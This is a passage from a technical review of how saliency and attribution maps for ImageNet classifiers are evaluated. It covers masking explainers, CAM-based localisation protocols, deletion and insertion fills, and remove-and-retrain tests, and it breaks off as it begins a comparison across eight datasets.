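| Everything | 100% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 10.7 |
| Whole dog | 30% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| Head only | 10% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.001 | 0.95 | 11.8 |

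The mask covering the whole dog has the lowest loss, although the head alone is enough for the classifier, because the classifier can still recognise the dog from its body when the head is missing. The objective therefore tends to favour masks that cover whole objects, which also helps on localisation scores. The example uses $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, as in the paper, and a weight of 10 on area. Dabkowski and Gal list 10 for smoothness and 0.001 for area, but the area term could then never exceed 0.001, so they may have swapped the two weights.

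### Training and test images of four explainers

Three later studies changed the objective or the data. *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction* (Żołna, Geras and Cho, 2018) trained a masking network against a changing pool of classifiers instead of a fixed one. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared many versions of the objective. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) trained a network that returns a separate mask for every class.

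| Study | Training images for the explainer | Images for choosing settings | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal | 250,000 ILSVRC 2012 training images | Not stated | ILSVRC 2012 validation |
| Żołna and colleagues | ILSVRC 2012 training images | Versions compared on the validation images | ILSVRC 2012 validation |
| Phang and colleagues | ILSVRC 2012 training images | 50,000 training images with boxes | ILSVRC 2012 validation |
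| Stalder and colleagues | VOC-2007 training set, 90% of the COCO-2014 training set | VOC-2007 validation set, the other 10% of COCO | VOC-2007 test, COCO-2014 validation |

All four tested the explainer on images outside its training set, but none trained it on images that were new to the classifier. Stalder and colleagues used ImageNet only indirectly, by starting from classifiers that others had trained on it.

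Dabkowski and Gal's masks failed the box test on 36.7% of validation images when the classifier being explained was ResNet-50, 36.9% when it was GoogLeNet and 39.8% when it was AlexNet. Every masking network took its first layers from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, regardless of the classifier being explained. The masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, therefore relied on features that AlexNet may not have.

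The masking network of Żołna and colleagues failed on 53.5% of images when trained against one fixed classifier, and on 36.1% when the classifier kept training on masked pictures. They attribute the higher failure rate to masks that fooled the fixed classifier without hiding the object. When they filled in those masked areas from the surrounding pixels, other classifiers could often recognise the object again. They chose the final version by its validation score, but the closest alternatives scored 36.2% and 36.5%, so this choice can hardly have affected the result.

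Phang and colleagues kept the validation images out of their tuning. Their best recipe failed on 33.2% of the 50,000 tuning images and, after longer training, on 35.8% of the validation images. The gap may mean that the tuning score was too optimistic, that the classifier had already learned the tuning images, or that those images were easier. A box around the whole picture failed on 50.9% of the tuning images, while Dabkowski and Gal found that it failed on 59.7% of the validation images. The tuning images may show larger objects, or the two groups may have cropped their pictures differently.

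Phang and colleagues also trained the masking network on only ten images per class. Its error was 0.7 points higher than that of a network trained for the same number of steps on all the training images, and 2.7 points higher than that of the fully trained version. Ten images from each of 1,000 classes gave better results than 125 images from each of 100 classes, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. The masking network is small, and its input comes from the classifier's upper layers, which probably already contain most of the information it needs.

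This result makes it practical to train an explainer on images that weren't used to train the classifier. A researcher could train it on ten of the 50 validation images in each class and keep the other 40 for tuning and testing. Comparing that explainer with one trained on ten images per class from the classifier's training set would show whether it matters that the classifier was trained on the same images.

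### Reasons or object positions

A masking network could score well on localisation by learning where objects are, without learning why the classifier chose its label. When Dabkowski and Gal always gave their network the correct class, it ignored the class and masked the most prominent object. They solved this by giving it a wrong class in 30% of training cases and applying only the area penalty in those cases, so that the best mask was an empty one.

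The mask now depends on the class, but for a wrong class, ImageNet's label alone determines that the mask should be empty, even if the classifier would have given that class a high probability. If the classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, the explainer may therefore return almost nothing for "cat", although users particularly need explanations of such mistakes.

The masking network of Żołna and colleagues does not receive a class as input, and it can find objects from classes it never trained on, much as a general object finder would. They left out 50 classes and trained both the classifier and the masking network on the other 950. The error on the missing classes was 36.7%, compared with 35.6% when training included them. When training used only 200 classes, the error on the same 50 rose to 46.5%.

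Żołna and colleagues wanted to find all the evidence that any classifier could use. They describe pictures made of two identical halves, where one classifier uses only the left half and another only the right. Their method should mark both halves, which would misdescribe each classifier. Phang and colleagues accept that maps trained against a changing pool of classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting one specific classifier, but these maps did best on localisation.

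Phang and colleagues offer two tests in reply. First, they repeated the weight randomisation from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that the masks changed more as they randomised more of the classifier's layers. But their masking network takes the classifier's activations as input, so randomising the classifier would disrupt the masks even if the network only located objects. Second, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from the training images, and new classifiers trained on those images were much less accurate. A mask that only covered the object would probably have the same effect.

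Stalder and colleagues tested whether masks are specific to a class. The table shows the average probability of "cat" for photographs that contain a cat, after they applied either the cat mask or the dog mask. The last row shows the results for their network when trained with Dabkowski and Gal's loss.

| Method | No mask | Cat mask | Dog mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues' explainer | 72.8% | 60.6% | 6.3% |
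| Grad-CAM | 72.8% | 43.7% | 9.0% |
| RISE | 72.8% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.8% | 72.6% | 59.2% |

A good class-specific method should have a high value under the cat mask and a low one under the dog mask, and the paper's explainer comes closest to this. The result rules out a network that masks any prominent object, but a network that has learned to outline cats and dogs separately would also pass.

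Better evidence comes from a photograph of a train, where their explainer and the other methods all marked the tracks as well as the train. An explainer that only located trains would have left out the tracks. But in a photograph of a boat, Grad-CAM marked only the water and another method marked mostly the boat, and the picture doesn't show which is right. A stronger test would train one classifier on photographs with a watermark on every cat and another on the same photographs without the watermark. An explainer that has learned what the classifier relies on should mark the watermark only for the first classifier.

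Stalder and colleagues trained their explainer with the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions, assuming that the classifier does very well on its training images. If it does, labels and predictions nearly always agree, so the choice makes little difference during training. But the explainer then has very few of the classifier's mistakes to learn from. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation results suggest that the classifier would misclassify many of these images if it had not trained on them, and those mistakes might be useful examples for an explainer.

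### Why class labels alone cannot locate an object

Researchers in *weakly supervised object localisation* try to find objects using a network trained only on class labels. Their methods resemble attribution methods, and they test them on the same ILSVRC 2012 bounding boxes. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* that the task has no general solution without information about where the objects are.

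Their argument treats an image as a collection of patches, each showing one cue, such as a duck's head, its feet or water. Even a perfect learner can work out from class labels only how strongly each cue suggests a duck. To separate the duck from the background, it must apply a threshold to those probabilities. This works only if, for every foreground cue $M^{\text{fg}}$ and background cue $M^{\text{bg}}$,

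$$\frac{p(\text{duck} \mid M^{\text{fg}})}{p(\text{duck} \mid M^{\text{bg}})} \geq 1 .$$

Suppose half of all images show ducks. Feet make up 1% of the patches in duck images and 0.1% in the others, while water makes up 50% of the patches in duck images and 2% in the others. A patch of feet then comes from a duck image with probability $0.01/0.011 \approx 0.91$, and a patch of water with probability $0.50/0.52 \approx 0.96$. Any threshold on this probability that is low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues suggest adding background pictures without ducks. If this raised water's share of the patches in the other images to 20%, the probability for a water patch would fall to about 0.71, and a threshold could separate feet from water.

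A classifier may recognise an object by the water around it, or a car by the road beneath it. A faithful map would then have to mark the water or road, even though it lies outside the object's bounding box. A researcher who uses boxes to choose an explanation method's settings will prefer settings that hide this evidence. Tuning on boxes can therefore make a map less faithful, even if the tuning images are separate from the test images.

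### Thresholds and separate tuning images

The standard method for this task is *class activation mapping* (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. It requires a network that averages each of its last feature maps $g_d$ over the whole image and then combines the averages with a weight $W_{cd}$ for each class. Applying the weights before averaging gives a class score at every position:

$$f_c(i,j) = \sum_d W_{cd}\, g_d(i,j).$$

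CAM often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a face. Later methods tried to spread the map over the whole object, and published localization accuracy on ImageNet rose from 43.6% to 48.7%. This measure counts an image as correct only if both the box and the predicted class are right.

Choe and colleagues found that researchers had used box information in different ways when developing these methods. CAM drew its box around pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, and another method used 15%. One group chose its threshold by looking at a few example maps, and another searched over a grid of values. Several groups compared versions of their method on the test images. A fixed threshold can also make a method appear to improve on CAM. A method that spreads its scores more evenly produces a larger box at 20%, even if CAM would produce an equally good box at a lower threshold.

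Using the test images to choose among settings can raise a score by chance alone. Suppose 30 settings all have a true accuracy of 63%. On 1,000 test images, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the best of 30 independent scores would be about 3 points too high on average. With 10,000 images, the excess would be about 1 point. Scores on the same images tend to be correlated, so the real excess is smaller, but it could still exceed many published differences between methods.

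The new protocol uses three separate sets of images. The network trains on the ILSVRC 2012 training images with class labels only. The researcher chooses settings on a small set with bounding boxes and uses the test set only for the final score. Choe and colleagues used validation images as the test set. They report 10,000 images, ten per class, so they either used a fifth of the 50,000 official validation images or misstated the number.

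Choe and colleagues tuned the methods on ImageNetV2, which other researchers had made as a new test set because repeated use of the validation images might have led to overfitting. ImageNetV2 had no boxes, so Choe and colleagues drew 18,532 of them on the 10,000 images in one of its three versions. Using ImageNetV2 for the final test would have been stricter, because the inventors of the later methods had already seen validation scores while developing them. But any such advantage would have favoured the later methods over CAM, so it cannot explain why they failed to improve on it.

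Choe and colleagues tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method on each network and dataset. To save time on ImageNet, they ran the search with a tenth of the training images. They avoided the problem of fixed thresholds by scoring each map at whichever threshold gave the method its best result on the test set. This treats the methods equally, but the scores are slightly higher than a user could expect if they had to choose a threshold in advance.

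### CAM against five later methods

The five later methods change how the network trains. Hide-and-Seek (HaS) hides random patches of the training images. ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions so the network has to use others. SPG adds training targets that the network makes from its own maps, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another.

Choe and colleagues tested them with three networks on three datasets: ImageNet, CUB (bird photographs) and part of OpenImages (a collection with outlines of objects). Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison in a longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, using a stricter box score that averages over three levels of required overlap. The table gives CAM's scores and each later method's difference from them, in percentage points.

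| Method | ImageNet, first version | All datasets, first version | ImageNet, journal version | All datasets, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 63.8 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| HaS | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

No later method clearly beat CAM. HaS and CutMix were slightly ahead over all datasets in the first version, but not in the journal version. Part of the difference comes from the choice of checkpoint. The first version used the checkpoint that scored best on the tuning images, but localisation scores fluctuate widely early in training, and the researchers later concluded that the early peaks were noise. The journal version uses the final checkpoint.

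Scaling each map by dividing it by its maximum, without first subtracting its minimum, raised CAM's average on ImageNet from 62.4% to 63.5%. This gain was larger than any later method's gain over CAM on ImageNet in either version.

Giving every method the same number of trials is somewhat unfair to the more complicated ones, because 30 random combinations cover CAM's two settings far more thoroughly than SPG's eight. On CUB, 43% of ACoL's trials and 37% of SPG's failed to train properly. A longer search might have helped both. However, most of the methods did as well as in their original papers or better, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole result. The main exception was ADL, which reached only 39.2% on CUB with one network, compared with a published 52.4%. Choe and colleagues attribute this to shorter training.

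The settings also ranked similarly on the tuning images and the test images. *Kendall's tau* measures agreement between two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the journal version, it averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 on ImageNet, depending on the method. ImageNetV2 therefore works well for tuning, even though its photographs were collected later.

The journal version also applied the protocol to attribution methods on OpenImages, scoring how well each map separated the object's pixels from the rest. Integrated gradients did best among them at 57.5%, ahead of plain gradients at 54.8% but behind CAM at 60.5%. These maps needed heavy blurring to do well, and Choe and colleagues chose the amount on the tuning images. A method's localisation score can therefore depend on a processing step that has little to do with the explanation itself.

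Phang and colleagues followed the same principle by taking tuning images from the training set, and Stalder and colleagues also kept tuning and test images separate. These papers date from 2020 and 2022, so they don't show whether researchers in 2025 and 2026 follow the protocol.

### Training directly on the boxes

Researchers who need boxes to choose settings could also use them to train a localiser. Choe and colleagues tried this, using the same tuning images to train a simple network to separate foreground from background. In the first version of their paper, the network scored 66.3% on ImageNet with ten boxed images per class, against 63.5% for CAM. In the journal version, they first tuned the network on a fifth of the boxed images, and it overtook CAM with only three images per class. On CUB, with about five images per class, it scored 85.0% against CAM's 70.8%, probably because every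 picture in CUB shows a bird.

Choe and colleagues conclude that someone who has a few bounding boxes and wants to find objects should probably train on them. For explanation research, the result is a reason to be cautious about localisation scores. On ImageNet, the box-trained network localised objects better on average than CAM and all five later methods, although it has no information about which class the classifier chose or why.

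## Localisation and pixel-removal tests on ImageNet images

ImageNet photographs tend to show one large object near the middle, which is partly why a network trained only on bounding boxes can beat attribution methods at localisation. A map can match the annotators' box without depending on the classifier, so localisation scores depend on which validation images a researcher keeps. Deletion and insertion scores depend on the network's confidence and on what replaces the removed pixels.

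### Large, central objects

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) cites Choe and colleagues' finding that a centred Gaussian, the same smooth bump for every picture, reaches about 52% localisation accuracy on ImageNet. CAM averaged 63.5% in the first version of Choe and colleagues' study, only about 11 points higher than the Gaussian, which ignores the network.

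Object size explains much of this. If the annotators' box covers a share $a$ of the picture, a box around the whole picture has an intersection over union of $a$ with it, so it passes the test whenever $a$ is above 0.5. Dabkowski and Gal found that the whole-picture box failed on 59.7% of validation images, so roughly 40% of the images must have an annotated box that large, and almost any widely spread map passes on those images.

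Nourelahi and colleagues removed these images before comparing nine attribution methods on 12 networks. They also removed every image with more than one box, to avoid ambiguous pictures of several objects. The size filter reduces the whole-picture box's score to zero, but guessing the centre still has an advantage. Suppose a picture measures 100 by 100 units and the object's box measures 60 by 60, centred 10 units to the right of the picture's centre. The box covers 36% of the picture, so the image stays in. A 60 by 60 box at the picture's centre shares 3,000 square units with the object's box, and together they cover 4,200. The overlap is 0.71, so a guess made without using the network clearly passes. Scoring a centred Gaussian on the filtered images would show how much of this advantage remains.

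ImageNet's boxes mark only the labelled class, so the filter on the number of boxes removes a photograph of three dogs but keeps one of a desk with one monitor, one keyboard and one mouse. Many of the validation images that show several classes therefore probably pass the filter, and a map that correctly marks a second object still counts as a miss.

Removing images with several instances of an object can also hide differences between methods. Sakowicz found that replacing the square cells of RISE with polygons helped more on such images. The polygons generally improved insertion and deletion scores, but they improved pointing game results only when the hidden patches were large.

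### Random and correctly classified images

Nourelahi and colleagues drew two kinds of sample from the filtered images, one of 2,000 random images and one of 2,000 images that both an ordinary network and an adversarially robust network of the same design classified correctly. An *adversarially robust* network is trained on images with small alterations chosen to fool it, which makes it harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal photographs.

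The table gives localisation scores averaged over ten networks, five of each kind. Extremal perturbation searches for the regions of preset sizes that matter most to the class score, and meaningful perturbation searches for the smallest patch that lowers the score when blurred.

| Method | Pointing game, correct images | Pointing game, random images | Box test, correct images | Box test, random images |
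|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 85.3% | 78.0% | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 89.7% | 84.6% | 59.1% | 47.4% |
| RISE | 91.4% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 42.6% |
| Plain gradients | 78.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% |
| LIME | 78.0% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 35.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 82.2% | 77.1% | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| SHAP | 81.9% | 76.9% | 42.6% | 36.4% |
| Meaningful perturbation | 70.1% | 65.6% | 31.6% | 25.7% |

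Every score is 4 to 14 points lower on the random images, probably because these include misclassified pictures, in which the network detects little evidence for the labelled class and a map of that class has little to highlight. The drop varies by method. In the box test, RISE leads plain gradients by 9.7 points on correctly classified images but by only 2.2 on random ones. LIME falls from fifth place to seventh, and in the pointing game extremal perturbation overtakes RISE.

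The same three methods lead on both samples, so the choice of sample would not change which methods a researcher shortlists for general use. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks depends more on the sample. On correctly classified images, the two had similar localisation scores, except with gradient methods, where the robust networks did better. On random images there was a second exception, as the ordinary networks did better with methods that hide parts of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76% of validation images correctly and the robust version 56%, so a random sample contains many more of the robust network's mistakes. This difference in accuracy could explain the ordinary networks' advantage even if the maps were equally good whenever the networks were right.

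### Tiling several images into one

Some researchers avoid bounding boxes by tiling photographs of different classes into a grid and asking which tile a map marks. In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used grids of two by two photographs. A convolutional network can process such a picture because its filters slide over an image of any size and it averages the results before choosing a class. Let $A^+(p)$ be the positive score of pixel $p$. For the class shown in tile $x_i$ of an $n$ by $n$ grid, the *grid pointing* score is

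$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n^2} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)} .$$

A map whose positive scores add up to 60 in the correct tile and to 10, 20 and 10 in the others gets 0.60. An even spread over four tiles gets 0.25, and so does a centred Gaussian, because the tiles meet at the centre of the grid. Positive scores anywhere in the correct tile count, so marking the road beneath a car does not lower a map's result.

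The score assumes that all the evidence for a class lies in its own tile. To make this likely, Rao and colleagues used only validation images that the network classified with at least 0.99 confidence. The assumption can still fail. In one grid with two dog breeds, the second dog influenced the class score for the first, so a map that marked both dogs could have been right.

In a stricter test, DiFull, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output. The other tiles cannot affect that output, so any importance a map assigns to them is certainly wrong. The grid also has two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that mark everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it. A milder version, DiPart, separates only the outputs, so neighbouring tiles can still have some influence near their borders.

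The rankings changed sharply between the tests. When Rao and colleagues applied gradient methods to the input pixels of VGG11 and ResNet-18, positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right tile as inside it. On DiFull, the same methods were nearly perfect, which was almost guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM did well on ordinary grids but worse on DiFull, where it marked both photographs of the repeated class. It averages gradients over the whole picture, so its map does not show which of the two the output depends on.

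Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage comes from explaining only the last part of the network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients at the same late layer, it localised about as well as Grad-CAM. On VGG11, integrated gradients at the input did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer after smoothing with a very wide filter. Choe and colleagues also found that gradient maps needed heavy blurring to localise well, so the benefit of blurring does not depend on mosaics.

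RISE did poorly in all the tests, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per picture, while RISE's inventors used 4,000 or 8,000 on pictures a quarter of the size. None of these tests can check whether a map is accurate within the correct tile. A method that marked the correct dog's tail would score as well as one that marked its head, even if the network had used only the head.

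In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) measured how consistent the ranking of explanation methods is across mosaics. Each mosaic has two photographs of the target class and two of other classes, so a map that spreads its positive scores evenly puts half of them on the target class. They compared eight methods on 10,000 mosaics covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on two small sets with two classes each. The table shows *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every mosaic and about 0 if the orders are random.

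| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All 1,000 classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Agreement almost disappears for the mountain dogs, presumably because much of the evidence for one breed is also visible in pictures of the other. The ranking of methods also depends on the network. On the large set, LIME had the best average score for ResNet-50 but only the fifth best for VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first.

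Different mosaics were hard for different methods. For the cats and cars, the correlations between the methods' scores were mostly near zero, and the highest was 0.54. Removing "difficult" images based on one method's results would therefore favour that method over the others.

Fresz and colleagues also tested four of the methods on negative scores, which mark evidence against a class, by calculating what share of the scores on the wrong photographs was negative. On the large set with ResNet-50, the best average was below 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. A method can therefore be good at locating evidence for a class and still be unreliable at locating evidence against it.

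Mosaics are unusual inputs for these networks. ResNet-50's top prediction was one of the two classes for only 44.5% of the cat and car mosaics. A good score on mosaics shows that a map separates the evidence for two classes in an artificial picture, but not that it explains an ordinary prediction. Fresz and colleagues also point out that a map with a single marked pixel could get a perfect score.

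Fresz and colleagues built the two small sets from ImageNet training photographs. They expected no relevant leakage and report that experiments with unseen images confirmed this. These experiments come close to the missing comparison of seen and unseen images on ILSVRC 2012, but each set covers only two classes, and they give no figures. The reported result is some evidence against a large effect on mosaic scores, but a small effect or a change in the order of the methods remains possible.

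### Confidence and pixel removal

Differences in confidence also distort comparisons between networks on deletion and insertion. Nourelahi and colleagues found that robust networks always did better on deletion and worse on insertion than ordinary networks of the same design. The robust networks are much less confident, which lowers both scores, and a low score is good on deletion but bad on insertion.

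The table gives their averages for correctly classified images. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, divide each score by the average confidence.

| Network | Confidence | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion ÷ confidence | Insertion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 0.56 | 0.057 | 0.496 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
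| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 0.78 | 0.073 | 0.632 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| GoogLeNet, robust | 0.49 | 0.051 | 0.428 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-161, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.780 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| DenseNet-161, robust | 0.66 | 0.054 | 0.579 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

After this correction, the robust network does better on insertion in every pair, the opposite of the original result. The other two designs in the study, AlexNet and MobileNet-v2, behave like ResNet-50. The correction is rough because it divides one average by another and ignores that confident predictions are harder to change. But it shows that confidence can determine which kind of network appears easier to explain.

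Across networks, average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the average deletion score. Across individual images, the correlation was 0.78. Deletion and insertion scores had a correlation of 0.86, so a map that scored well on insertion usually scored poorly on deletion. Both scores correlated only weakly with localisation, with values between −0.10 and 0.18.

For RISE, switching from correctly classified images to random ones lowered the insertion score from 0.57 to 0.36, which counts as worse, and the deletion score from 0.07 to 0.04, which counts as better. The network's lower confidence on the random images explains both changes, whereas a change in the quality of the maps would not.

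Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using these tests to compare networks whose confidence differs. Comparing methods on a single network is safer.

### What replaces the removed pixels

Even on a single network, the value used to fill removed pixels can change which method scores best. A linear model multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results, so replacing pixel $x_i$ with the value $c$ changes the output by $(c - x_i)\,w_i$. The invented example below uses brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with mid-grey at 0.5.

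| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | Change with black fill | Change with grey fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The best deletion order starts with the pixel whose replacement lowers the output most. That pixel is B with a black fill and A with a grey fill. Painting B grey brightens it and raises the output, even though B contributes more than A to the original prediction. Each order describes the effect of replacing pixels with a particular colour, so neither is correct in general.

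*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that for linear models, when deleted pixels are set to zero, RISE, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the method that hides one patch at a time all give the best deletion order. At least in this simple case, RISE therefore benefits from a test that removes pixels the same way it does.

They also claim that plain gradients are best when the fill adds random noise between 0 and 1, but their proof appears to have a sign error. The noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. Removing the pixels with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest deletion score, and this is the reverse of the gradient order. Plain gradients would be best if the noise darkened pixels on average. The error does not affect their broader conclusion that the best order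 depends on the fill.

Their experiments support that conclusion for real networks. They scored more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 validation images and 11 fills, including noise, single colours, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one fill to another. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but they argue that this stability is misleading. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything the network had trained on, measured by the distance between the network's internal representation of the altered image and its nearest neighbour. For deletion, about 80% of the score came from images closer to normal ones. Insertion may therefore mostly reward maps that quickly make an abnormal image resemble a normal one again.

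Another group had proposed a measure called *symmetric relevance gain*, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to make the result depend less on the fill. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings also changed when they included fills that removed information more thoroughly.

The fill that replaces removed pixels should remove the evidence without making the picture unlike those the network was trained on. None of the standard fills did both well. Most still led the network to predict some class with confidence when they covered an entire picture. Painting in a realistic background can put the evidence back. If a network recognises a husky by the snow around it, replacing the removed snow with new snow leaves the prediction intact and makes a correct map look wrong.

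Picard and colleagues suggest a separate fill for each network, an artificial image designed to bring the activations just before the last layer to zero. It gave a better balance than the standard fills on their two measures. That does not show that it ranks explanation methods correctly, and networks are harder to compare when each has its own fill. Until researchers agree on a fill, a lead that appears with only one is weak evidence that a method is better.

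### Remove and retrain

A different response to strange-looking images is to let a network learn from them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name *remove and retrain*, or ROAR. The researcher follows four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every image in the training, validation and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's highest-scoring pixels, for example 90%, with a fill value.
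3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat the process for other shares and other methods.

The new network has trained on images with missing pixels, so it should no longer make errors just because pixels are missing. A large fall in accuracy is therefore supposed to show that the map found the important pixels.

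Explanations are usually scored only on validation images, and ROAR is the main exception. On ILSVRC 2012, it needs maps for the about 1.28 million photographs used to train the original classifier. ROAR uses these maps to remove pixels, trains a new network on the altered photographs, and tests it on unseen photographs altered in the same way. If memorisation changes which pixels the maps highlight, the removed pixels will be in different places in the training and test sets, and the new network will do worse for a reason unrelated to the quality of the explanation. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

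A more familiar objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose the original classifier recognises dogs by their heads alone, and a map correctly marks the heads. After the researcher removes them, the new network can learn to recognise dogs by their bodies. Its accuracy stays high, so the correct map fails the test. High accuracy after removal shows only that the altered images still contain useful information. That information may be in pixels the original classifier did not use, or in the shape of the removed region, which can match the outline of a dog.

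Hooker and colleagues reported that many popular methods did no better under ROAR than removing pixels at random. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026) attribute much of this result to how ROAR treats negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image longest. These pixels often lie on the object and carry a lot of information about it.

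The softmax function can make part of a dog count against "dog". In a hypothetical case, a network has logits of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "wolf", so the probability of "dog" is 0.73. A pointed ear then adds 0.5 to the dog logit and 1.5 to the wolf logit. Both become 2.5, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.50. The ear therefore gets a negative score for "dog" even though it raises the dog logit. Once the stronger evidence is removed from the training images, a new network can learn to recognise dogs by such ears.

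Cai and colleagues propose two changes to ROAR. The first ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so that strongly negative pixels are also removed. The second keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest. In an example with integrated gradients, they kept 10% of the pixels under each scheme. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels gave over 20% higher accuracy than the original ROAR, which keeps the lowest-scoring ones. Ranking by absolute value gave the lowest accuracy of the three, 6% below random removal. The scores therefore did contain information about the images that the original ROAR did not detect.

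The weakness of the second repair is that a map that simply outlines the labelled object leaves the new network plenty to learn from, even if the original classifier relied on the background. Cai and colleagues reduce this problem by retraining only the original network's last layer on the altered images, so the lower layers can use only features they had already learned. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The retrained layer can still give a feature more weight than the original layer did, so the test doesn't measure the original model alone, though it comes closer than full retraining does.

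Nourelahi and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because running it for nine methods and 12 networks would have taken too much computation. A version that needs less computation could make such comparisons possible, although it still uses training images and needs a map for each image it alters.

### How many images are enough

Computation also limits the number of images in other tests. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 variants of methods that hide parts of an image. This took nearly a billion runs of the classifiers. They used the first validation image of each class, 1,000 in all, and scored the maps by symmetric relevance gain. They also ran what they call a limited evaluation on all 50,000 images and found no statistically significant difference.

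This gives modest support for using 1,000 images to estimate the average score of similar methods on the full validation set. The paper gives no figures for the check, and failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. A check on a few variants could also miss a change in the order of two methods with similar scores.

Whether 1,000 images are enough depends on the size of the gap between methods. In Petsiuk and colleagues' results, RISE beat LIME on deletion by 0.014. If the per-image difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, this gap would equal two standard errors at about 800 images, and a gap half as large would need about 3,300. Pass-or-fail tests are noisier. A localisation accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points on 1,000 images and 0.2 on 50,000. Most of the differences between CAM and its successors on ImageNet were smaller than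 1.5 points.

The finding also does not apply to samples chosen in other ways. Nourelahi and colleagues used 2,000 images in each sample, twice as many as Pihlgren and Främling, and the box score of RISE still differed by 14 points between samples. Adding more correctly classified images would have made the score on those images more precise, but no closer to the score on random images.

A method's settings can matter more than either choice. In Pihlgren and Främling's experiments with random masks, RISE scored 16.0% and LIME 6.8% when each used 50 masked copies of an image. With 4,000 or 8,000 copies, depending on the network, RISE scored 25.6% and LIME 25.8%. Testing on more images would have measured the gap at 50 copies more accurately without revealing that it nearly disappears with more copies.

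Testing on one image per class also gives almost no information about how well a method works on individual classes. A researcher testing a method on ferrets or desktop computers has only 50 validation images of each, before removing any with doubtful labels.

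## The same methods on different datasets

Testing on more ILSVRC 2012 images makes a ranking of explanation methods more precise, but it does not show whether the ranking holds for other kinds of images. A method that ranks first on photographs of animals may do badly on X-rays or handwritten digits.

### Attribution maps on eight datasets

In a 2022 preprint, Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The datasets included Caltech-256, which contains photographs of objects, and Places365, which contains photographs of scenes. They revised the analysis for a journal version in 2024.

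| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Small network with two convolutional layers |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | ResNet-20 |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places365 | ResNet-18 |

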